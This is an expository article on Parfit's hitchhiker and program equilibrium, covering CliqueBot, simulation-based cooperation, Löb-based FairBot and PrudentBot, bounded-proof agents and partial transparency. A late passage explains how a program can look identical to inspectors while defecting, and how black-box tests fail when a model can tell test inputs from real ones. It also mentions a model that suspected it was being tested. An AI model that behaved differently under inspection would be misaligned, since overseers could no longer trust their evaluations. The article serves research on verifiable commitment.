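# Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent AI agents: program equilibrium and verifiable commitment

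## The hitchhiker's problem and its version for computer programs

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about promises that nobody can enforce. A traveller stranded in a desert asks a passing driver for a lift and can pay only after arrival, when paying brings the traveller no benefit. If the driver can tell which travellers will pay and helps only them, a traveller who would not pay stays in the desert. Decision theorists use the case to compare theories of rational choice, because some otherwise sensible theories do badly in it.

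Open-source game theory studies a related situation, in which the players act through computer programs that first read each other's source code. Both problems concern transparent agents, whose code or intentions another party can inspect before acting. AI agents are natural candidates because a developer can share a program's code, which nobody can do with a mind. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, include model weights, company bylaws and national constitutions among the devices the theory covers, along with ordinary code.

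### The traveller in the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tells the story in the first person. His car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he manages to stop the only other driver, a stranger. He cannot pay on the spot, but he promises a great reward at his house if the driver takes him home. Parfit stipulates that he is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also stipulates that he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

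Once the hitchhiker is home, handing over the reward would leave him worse off, so he would not do it. He knows this about himself, and because he cannot lie convincingly, the driver knows it too and leaves him in the desert for the night. If he had been disposed to keep promises even when doing so left him worse off, the driver would have taken him home.

Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep his promise, however much the decision would help him, because a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the hitchhiker can make that decision, he must already believe that he will stop being never self-denying, so he is a different sort of person from the one in the story.

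In the most widely circulated version today, the traveller is dying of thirst and the driver is as selfish as the traveller. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, cast the psychologist Paul Ekman, an expert at reading fleeting facial expressions, as the driver and set the fare at $100, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in town. Yudkowsky's later wiki entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, raises the fare to $1,000. There, the driver may also ask whether the traveller has really thought through what will happen in town, and watch the traveller's face during the answer. This prevents the traveller from getting a ride by sincerely intending to pay while half knowing that the intention will lapse.

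An agent that waits until it is in town to decide whether to pay will be left in the desert. At the cash machine, it would compare paying, which costs $1,000, with walking away, which costs nothing. The rescue would already have happened and nothing the agent did could undo it, so it would walk away. The agent can work this out while still in the desert, so it cannot honestly say that it will pay. The driver sees this and leaves without it. The agent has not miscalculated, since walking away is the better choice for an agent already in town, but the driver leaves it behind because it would make that choice.

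Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that both standard theories of rational choice lead to this result. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and once the traveller is in town, paying has no good effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, and for a traveller already in town, being $1,000 poorer is only bad news. Under functional decision theory, which they propose instead, the traveller asks which output of their decision procedure would be best, counting everything that depends on that procedure. The driver's reading of the traveller depends on it, so the traveller pays.

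Parfit held that, on the self-interest theory, a person has reason to make himself trustworthy if he can, but each later act of payment is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it should also be rational to act as though one had. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational advice can change over time in this way. People's intuitions do not settle whether paying is rational, since many who would pay the driver would also take both boxes in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares show to have the same structure as the hitchhiker's. In that variant, one glass box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a second glass box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

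The dispute matters less to someone who builds an agent. The builder chooses the agent's disposition before any driver appears, and at that point Parfit's self-interest theory, causal decision theory and functional decision theory all favour building an agent that pays.

### How well the driver must read

Suppose the rescue is worth V to the traveller, staying in the desert is worth 0, and the fare is c. The driver predicts whether the traveller will pay and gives a lift only to those expected to pay. The prediction is correct with probability p, both for travellers who would pay and for those who wouldn't.

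A traveller who would pay gets the lift with probability p and ends up with V − c, so the expected value is p(V − c). A traveller who would not pay gets the lift only when the driver errs, and then keeps everything, for an expected value of (1 − p)V. Being a payer is better when

p(V − c) > (1 − p)V, which rearranges to p > V/(2V − c).

Yudkowsky and Soares put V at $1,000,000 and c at $1,000. The threshold is then 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%.

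| Driver's accuracy | Traveller who pays | Traveller who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 70% | $699,300 | $300,000 |
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 |

At 50% accuracy, the driver's predictions are no better than chance, and a traveller who would pay after being rescued does $500 worse on average than one who would not, because willingness to pay has no effect on the chance of rescue. At almost any accuracy above that, the traveller who would pay does better. Yudkowsky and Soares give their driver 99% accuracy, far more than is needed for paying to come out ahead. Even at 70%, the traveller who pays does more than twice as well on average as the one who does not.

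The threshold is low because the fare is low. If the driver asks for $500,000, the traveller should be a payer only if the driver's accuracy exceeds two-thirds. At $900,000, the accuracy must exceed about 91%. As the fare approaches the full value of the rescue, the threshold approaches 100%.

The formula also assumes that the driver is equally good with both kinds of traveller, which need not be so. Let the driver pick up a share a of the payers and a share b of the non-payers. Being a payer is better when a(V − c) > bV, and with the fare at $1,000 this requires only that a be more than about 0.1% larger than b. So what the traveller needs is a driver who treats payers differently. A driver who takes everybody gives no reason to pay, however kind that is, and neither does one who takes nobody. (Whether a driver this inaccurate should stop at all is the driver's calculation, and it comes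 out very differently.)

### Programs that read each other

The driver in these stories reacts to the traveller and needs no reading in return. Matters get harder when each party wants to know what the other will do before committing itself, and the usual model for that is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with two robbers in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent. In the general form the two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With one convenient set of payoffs, player 1's listed first, the game looks like this:

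| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for player 2, so both defect and get 0, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In this game, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

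Yudkowsky explained in 2009 why the traveller's solution does not carry over directly to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two predictors. In the hitchhiker case, the driver's behaviour depends only on the traveller's predicted act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each predictor would cooperate only if the other's cooperation depended on its own, which leads to an infinite regress.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids the regress by having the players submit computer programs. In its example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open. In the program game based on this situation, each programmer writes a program that takes the text of the other's program as input and outputs an action. The programmers then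 receive the original game's payoffs for those two actions.

A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own program. In a two-player game, U₁(A, B) denotes what player 1 receives when player 1 submits program A and player 2 submits program B. The pair (A, B) is a program equilibrium if U₁(A, B) ≥ U₁(A′, B) for every program A′ player 1 could submit, and if the matching condition holds for player 2. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. Every program has to stop and produce an action, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a programming language without loops. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same definitions to study language models.

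Letting programs read each other undermines the usual argument for defecting. That argument holds the other player's action fixed and concludes that defecting is better whatever that action is. In the program game, a player cannot hold the other's action fixed while varying their own, because the other program has read theirs and may act differently if its text changes. This makes cooperation possible, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that two programs that ignore their input and always defect are still in equilibrium.

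The program game differs from the hitchhiker case in two respects. Both sides commit and each reads the other's program, whereas in the hitchhiker case only the traveller commits. The two sides also act at the same time, whereas the traveller acts after receiving the benefit. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, by Academian and Heighn, defines the problem by this order of events, a later sacrifice for an earlier gain.

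The program game also leaves out the traveller's worst difficulty, because the program that the other side reads is the one that then runs, with no chance to reconsider. A human traveller has several hours on the road to reconsider, and an AI agent that keeps deliberating after someone has inspected it might also do so.

### CliqueBot and the proof that it works

The program with which Tennenholtz first obtained cooperation is two lines long:

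```
if the other program's text is the same as mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Since 0 is less than 2, neither player gains by switching, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

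The proof holds however clever the replacement program is. CliqueBot compares the text of the two programs instead of predicting what the other one will do. This comparison always finishes, so CliqueBot avoids the regress of predictors predicting each other. Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. If the programming language doesn't let a program read its own text directly, the programmer can use a quine, a standard construction by which a program reproduces its own source code.

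The hitchhiker's problem partly remains here, since each copy of CliqueBot is in effect both driver and traveller to the other. Once the two texts have matched, a program that could still change its action would earn 3 by defecting against a partner that is about to cooperate. CliqueBot cooperates anyway, as the good traveller pays at the cash machine.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. But two CliqueBots written in slightly different ways defect against each other. Later programs avoid this by cooperating with non-copies as well.

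R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described this program, which cooperates with its copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, before Tennenholtz did. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) also credits Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* with the idea of a program game and a general theorem about the payoffs it can produce.

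### Which payoffs programs can sustain

Tennenholtz's version of that general theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 0, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. According to the theorem, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minimax value can be achieved in some program equilibrium.

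The proof uses a longer program similar to CliqueBot, whose text contains two lists. The first gives each player's agreed strategy. The second gives, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to its minimax value. The program compares every other program's text with its own. If player i's text differs, it carries out its own part of the punishment for player i from the second list. If all the texts match, it checks which player it is running for and follows that player's strategy from the first list. A player who switches programs alone therefore gets at most its minimax value, which is no more than it would have got from the agreed strategies.

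Because the program looks up whom it is running for, identical texts can give the players quite different roles. Take a lopsided agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only 40% of the time. Player 1 gets 2 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6:

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2.

Player 2 gets 2 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.6:

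0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6.

If either player switches to another program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Player 1 would lose at least 0.2 by switching and player 2 at least 2.6, so the arrangement is a program equilibrium, even though it is unfair. Player 1 can check the 40% probability without watching player 2 over many rounds, because it is written in the text that player 1's program reads.

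If player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y, then player 1's expected payoff is 3y − x and player 2's is 3x − y. In equilibrium, neither payoff can be below 0, because a program that always defects gets at least 0 against any other program. Each player must therefore cooperate at least a third as often as the other. In the most lopsided outcome in player 2's favor, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability one-third, so player 1 gets exactly 0 and player 2 gets about 2.67.

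Here, "feasible" payoffs are those that Tennenholtz's programs can reach by randomizing independently, without a shared coin. This restriction makes no difference for the payoffs above, because independent randomizing already reaches every average of the four outcomes. It does matter in games where taking turns defecting beats steady cooperation, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. For example, if the lone defector's payoff rises from 3 to 7, a shared coin that picks who defects would give each player 3 on average. Two programs that randomize independently at equal rates can reach at most 2.25 each, by cooperating three-quarters of the time.

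The theorem resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, in which players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection in later rounds. Here the game has only one round, and the threat is written into the program's text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is to defect, which does not hurt the punisher. In other games the punishment can hurt the punisher too, and the program must still carry it out. This resembles the traveller's payment, which is worth committing to in advance even though it is not worth making when the time comes.

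With so many equilibria, players also have to settle on the same one. Suppose player 1 submits the punishing program for equal cooperation, which would give each player 2, and player 2 submits the one for the 40% agreement. Each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects. Both players get 0, but both would have done better if they had submitted the same one of these two programs.

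## Choosing the test a program applies before it cooperates

CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's text matches its own. In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space is enough to break the match. The match also fails if one program is written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect", although the two instructions mean the same thing. Two people who write their programs independently will hardly ever produce the same text, so their CliqueBots will almost always defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other texts to accept, but Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer must then work out in advance which programs to trust, because CliqueBot can't do so itself.

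The programmer cares about how the other program will act, regardless of how it is written. A program can determine this by running the other program or by proving something about it.

### Running the other program

A program can run the other program, with its own source code as the input, and copy the action that results. This works against a program that doesn't simulate anything. Against a copy of itself, it never finishes, because each run starts another before reaching a decision.

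Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with one extra line:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the other program on this program's text and copy its action
```

When two of these programs play each other, each level of simulation has probability ε of ending the chain. The probability that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain eventually ends. Its average length is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 simulations if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it simulated, so both players' programs cooperate.

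To see whether a player could gain by switching, suppose that the player's new program cooperates with probability q when it reads Oesterheld's program. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the standard payoffs, a player's expected payoff is three times the other side's probability of cooperating minus the player's own, so the player who switched gets

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

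An unconditional defector has q = 0 and earns 3ε, which is 0.03 if ε is 0.01. If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with q and reaches its maximum of 2 at q = 1. No replacement program that halts can earn more than 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Like tit for tat, the program is slightly exploitable, since it loses ε on average to an unconditional defector. Lowering ε to 0.001 cuts this loss tenfold but raises the average chain to 999 simulations. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could avoid most of this work by detecting that both programs have this form and drawing the length of the chain at random instead of running it.

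One simulated action is sometimes too little evidence. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example that resembles the hitchhiker case. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or splits it fairly by returning $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run ends with a fair split. If player 2's program splits fairly with probability f, player 2's expected payoff in dollars is f[2f + 6(1 − f)]. This is $2 for a program that always splits fairly but $2.25 for one that does so three-quarters of the time, so player 2 gains by cheating occasionally. If player 1's program instead requires fair splits in two independent runs, the expected payoff is f²[2f + 6(1 − f)], which is highest when f = 1. The runs don't start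 an endless chain of simulations here because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anything.

With three players who all simulate each other, the chain becomes a branching tree. Each simulation can start two more, and for small ε the tree usually grows faster than the ε chance can cut it off. If h is the probability that the whole process ends, then

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

because either the program cooperates at once or both of its simulations have to end. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, h is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.01, the programs would halt only about 1% of the time.

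Their remedy is a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so that all branches end together. Storing the results of repeated simulations keeps the average running time finite. With this shared randomness, simulation can sustain any payoffs that a shared coin could produce and that give every player more than its minimax value.

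Without shared randomness, programs that only simulate each other cannot sustain some of the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates instead hire lawyers, all three get 9. Text-matching programs can sustain the equal split, because any change of text makes both of the other programs hire lawyers. But suppose the programs simulate each other and pirate 1's program defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the other two programs detects a defection in its simulations at most three-quarters of the time, and independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most nine-sixteenths of the time. Pirate 1 then averages 10.75 pieces. If the others retaliate by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages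 about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, leaving aside programs that punish by refusing to halt, programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot sustain the equal split here.

### Proving what the other program will do

Running a program requires no understanding of it, so simulation works even on a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about such a network's output may be impossible. But when proofs are available, a program can cooperate without giving defectors even the small gain of 3ε.

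Barasz and colleagues call the simplest such program FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about what PA itself can prove. For now, the search has no length limit. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program does too.

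It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, with each program defecting because it has no proof that the other will cooperate. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 decides between them. Write □P for "PA has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In words, if PA can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, then PA can prove P. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway, even though □P → P just expresses confidence in PA's own proofs. When P is a contradiction, □P → P amounts to saying that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

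Now take two FairBots that different people wrote in different ways. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA can prove each of the following lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is how the programs work: FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does, and the other way round.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
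3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements together contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form □P → P, with "A and B" as P, so Löb's theorem applies.

Since PA proves A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. The argument depends only on how the programs behave, so it also holds when they are written in different programming languages, and often when they use different proof systems.

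Oesterheld explained to Filan that proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other. The easiest case is a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is simple to prove about the program with the ε line, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's simulated action.

### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

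FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot gets 2 from this but could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake and illustrate it with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, but nobody would cooperate with it by going out and infecting their friends.

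PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot always cooperates, even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. PrudentBot cannot be exploited, and it cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

Oesterheld is less sure that defecting against CooperateBot is right when a strategist may have written the opponent. In the interview, he described a player who chooses at random among CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and further programs built on these in the same way. Against such a player, exploiting CooperateBot can lose more than it gains. Filan replied that most things in the world are not agents, and that a program should be able to defect when its defection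 would change nothing. They disagree about which opponents to expect, so a builder has to decide which ones the agent is likely to meet in the setting where it will work.

PrudentBot would defect against itself if it used PA for both of its proofs, so it has to search for the proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot in a stronger system. When PrudentBot plays itself, each copy needs a proof that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot does defect, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But proving that PA lacks a proof of some statement also proves that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and PA can't prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore use PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. This lets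 PA+1 prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, programs whose actions depend only on what they can prove about the other program's actions, either towards themselves or towards simpler modal agents such as DefectBot. A modal agent acts the same way towards any two opponents that provably behave alike, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues also show that PrudentBot needs its check on how the opponent acts towards DefectBot. A modal agent that checks only how its opponent acts towards it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. If it provably cooperated with FairBot, FairBot would provably cooperate in return, and the agent could not distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

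Barasz and colleagues found no best modal agent, and several reasons to doubt that a useful definition of "best" exists. Whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Their TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. They also describe a family of FairBots that use ever stronger assumptions of consistency, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot cooperates with only finitely many of them. JustBot shows that an agent that is safe against modal agents may be unsafe against other programs. It cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, whatever that program does to JustBot itself. No modal agent can exploit it, but an ordinary program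 that recognises FairBot's text can, by cooperating with FairBot alone.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a FairBot that checks every proof of up to k characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. CupodBot has the opposite default. It cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program defects against it.

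The limit k on proof length can change the outcome even in the simplest games. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters, but with k at a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

When DupocBot meets its own copy, it can cooperate only if it first finds a proof that the copy will cooperate. Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion. Those who did usually reasoned that the proof would have to show that the copy finds a proof that the original finds a proof, and so on, until it exceeded k characters.

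DupocBot cooperates with its copy when k is large enough. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved in 2016. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most k characters". If the proof system can prove that □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for all sufficiently large k, then p(k) has a proof of at most k characters for all k above some threshold. The proof avoids the regress by using a self-referential sentence, roughly "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate".

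Löb's theorem also makes two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, since a proof of defection is just as self-fulfilling. This surprises people too, because CupodBot seems kinder. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it, while DupocBot cooperates only if it finds proof that the other program will cooperate. But in both pairings, the programs end up taking whichever action they look for proof of, regardless of which outcome is better for the players, so a builder should make an agent look for proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues similarly argue that institutions should move from policies like CupodBot's to policies like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings.

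The programs can also be randomized. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability r if it proves that the other program cooperates with probability at least r. When r is at least one-half and k is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2r − 1, which is 90% if r is 95%.

A more serious obstacle is that the time needed to check all proofs up to length k grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues reply that the programmer can choose the search order. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they can stop almost immediately. However, a proof prepared in advance is less likely to fit the more the two programs differ.

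### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they must take opposite actions. This symmetry was hard to turn into a proof because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so a proof about one program might have no equally short counterpart for the other.

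In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture by choosing a proof system in which the exchange works. They add to PA one symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. Because nothing in the system distinguishes the two actions, swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

Suppose we swap the two actions everywhere in both programs, including in the statements they search for. Every search succeeds or fails as before, so each program now takes the opposite action. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the new match is the original with the players' positions exchanged. The two programs must therefore have taken opposite actions in the original match. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, DupocBot must defect and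 CupodBot must cooperate.

With the standard payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. The result holds for every k, so searching longer doesn't help CupodBot. An agent that cooperates when it finds no proof of defection can lose to one that cooperates with copies of itself.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. They also corrected an error in the earlier paper by Critch and colleagues, which describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects" and states that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough k, it defects against every program. The statement it tries to prove is equivalent to "I defect or the other program defects", so a proof that it defects would also prove that statement and make it defect.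 It follows by Löb's theorem that the program defects.

### Proving that a search has failed

Many programs choose an action because a search found nothing. To predict such a program, another program may need to prove that the search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof can be longer than any the search was allowed to consider.

Their argument uses a program they call AntiBot, which plays against its own copy. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No such proof can exist, because finding it would make AntiBot cooperate and the proof would be wrong. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. If the consequences of every failed search could be proved within the same limit k, there would be a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, but no such proof can exist.

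How much longer such proofs have to be is an open question, and the outcomes of some simple matches depend on the answer. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that the other program's search, which has the same limit, failed. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it did, the proof system could also prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of up to about k symbols derives a contradiction. Logicians know that a proof of this limited consistency exists for every length n and needs at least some fixed positive power of n symbols, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough.

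PrudentBot has the same problem, because its test involving DefectBot requires a proof that a search fails. With unlimited proofs, PA+1 supplies the missing assumption of consistency. Duclaux and colleagues also constructed a PrudentBot with limited proofs, which uses one proof system and one limit k for both of its searches. For large k, it defects against CooperateBot as intended. If the short proofs exist, it also cooperates with itself and with DupocBot, and if they don't, it defects against both. Until someone determines whether those proofs exist, DupocBot is the safer choice for a builder who needs copies of an agent to cooperate, though it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

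## Checking how much of an agent others can see

When the fare is $1,000, Parfit's traveller does better by being someone who would pay, even if the driver's guesses about who will pay are only slightly better than chance. The driver needs far more accurate guesses, because most travellers may be people who would not pay.

Suppose that 10% of travellers would pay the $1,000 and that the trip costs the driver $600. The driver reads 90% of payers and 90% of non-payers correctly. Out of 100 travellers, 9 of the 10 payers look like payers, but so do 9 of the 90 non-payers. Only half of the travellers who look like payers would pay, so the driver expects $500 from a trip that costs $600 and refuses everyone. At 99% accuracy, 9.9 payers and 0.9 non-payers look like payers. The expected payment rises to about $917, so the driver stops for travellers who look like payers.

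The driver breaks even at an accuracy of about 93%, where a payer is 13.5 times as likely to pass the check as a non-payer. For the traveller, a difference of about 0.1% was enough. The driver's threshold also depends on what share of travellers would pay. If half would, any accuracy above 60% would be enough.

Honest travellers suffer when the check is too weak. At 90% accuracy, all ten payers stay in the desert, though the driver would have made $400 on each. They would be better off with a stricter check, even one that sometimes rejected them by mistake. If the driver takes two independent readings, each 90% accurate, and helps only travellers who pass both, then 8.1 payers and 0.9 non-payers in every 100 travellers pass. The expected payment from each traveller who passes is $900, and 81% of the honest travellers get home. But the second reading adds nothing if it makes the same errors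 as the first.

### Programs that look the same and act differently

Duclaux and colleagues study a similar problem for programs that see only part of each other. In their model of partial transparency, each program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted. The program actually submitted determines this belief, but the belief may not identify it. At one extreme, the belief assigns probability 1 to the right program, as in the ordinary program game. At the other, the belief is the same whatever the other player submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

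Between these extremes, it matters whether a player can change what its program does without changing how it looks. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action the player might want, some other program looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, and each submits a single program instead of picking one at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

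If two programs cooperate with each other, player 1 can replace its program with one that looks the same but defects. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and player 1 gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, but mutual defection still is.

Black-box testing, in which an inspector sees only how a program responds to chosen inputs, can miss such switches, because a program can behave well on every test input and differently on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish test inputs from those it will meet in the real interaction. Simulating programs such as Oesterheld's meet this condition, because they run the other program on exactly the input it receives in the game. The condition is harder to meet with current language models. The UK AI Security Institute,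 which tests models before release, describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) a model that often considered that it might be in a test.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes as programs see more of each other. They used eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run the other program against simple test opponents and react to the result. Each program has a belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate it might be facing. It works out which candidates it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called the caution parameter. At a caution of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that it is facing one of those candidates.

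Under this rule, DupocBot is no longer protected against exploitation. It still looks for proofs that the candidates cooperate, but its actual opponent may not be one of the candidates that passed.

The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the one submitted. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance with behavioural signals, which count how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently, and syntactic signals, which compare the structure of their source code. To put both on one scale, they defined the transparency level as the fraction of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes. If eight programs are equally likely at first, a level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

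For each combination of caution and transparency, they listed the equilibria and simulated populations that started from random mixtures of the eight programs. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
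| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
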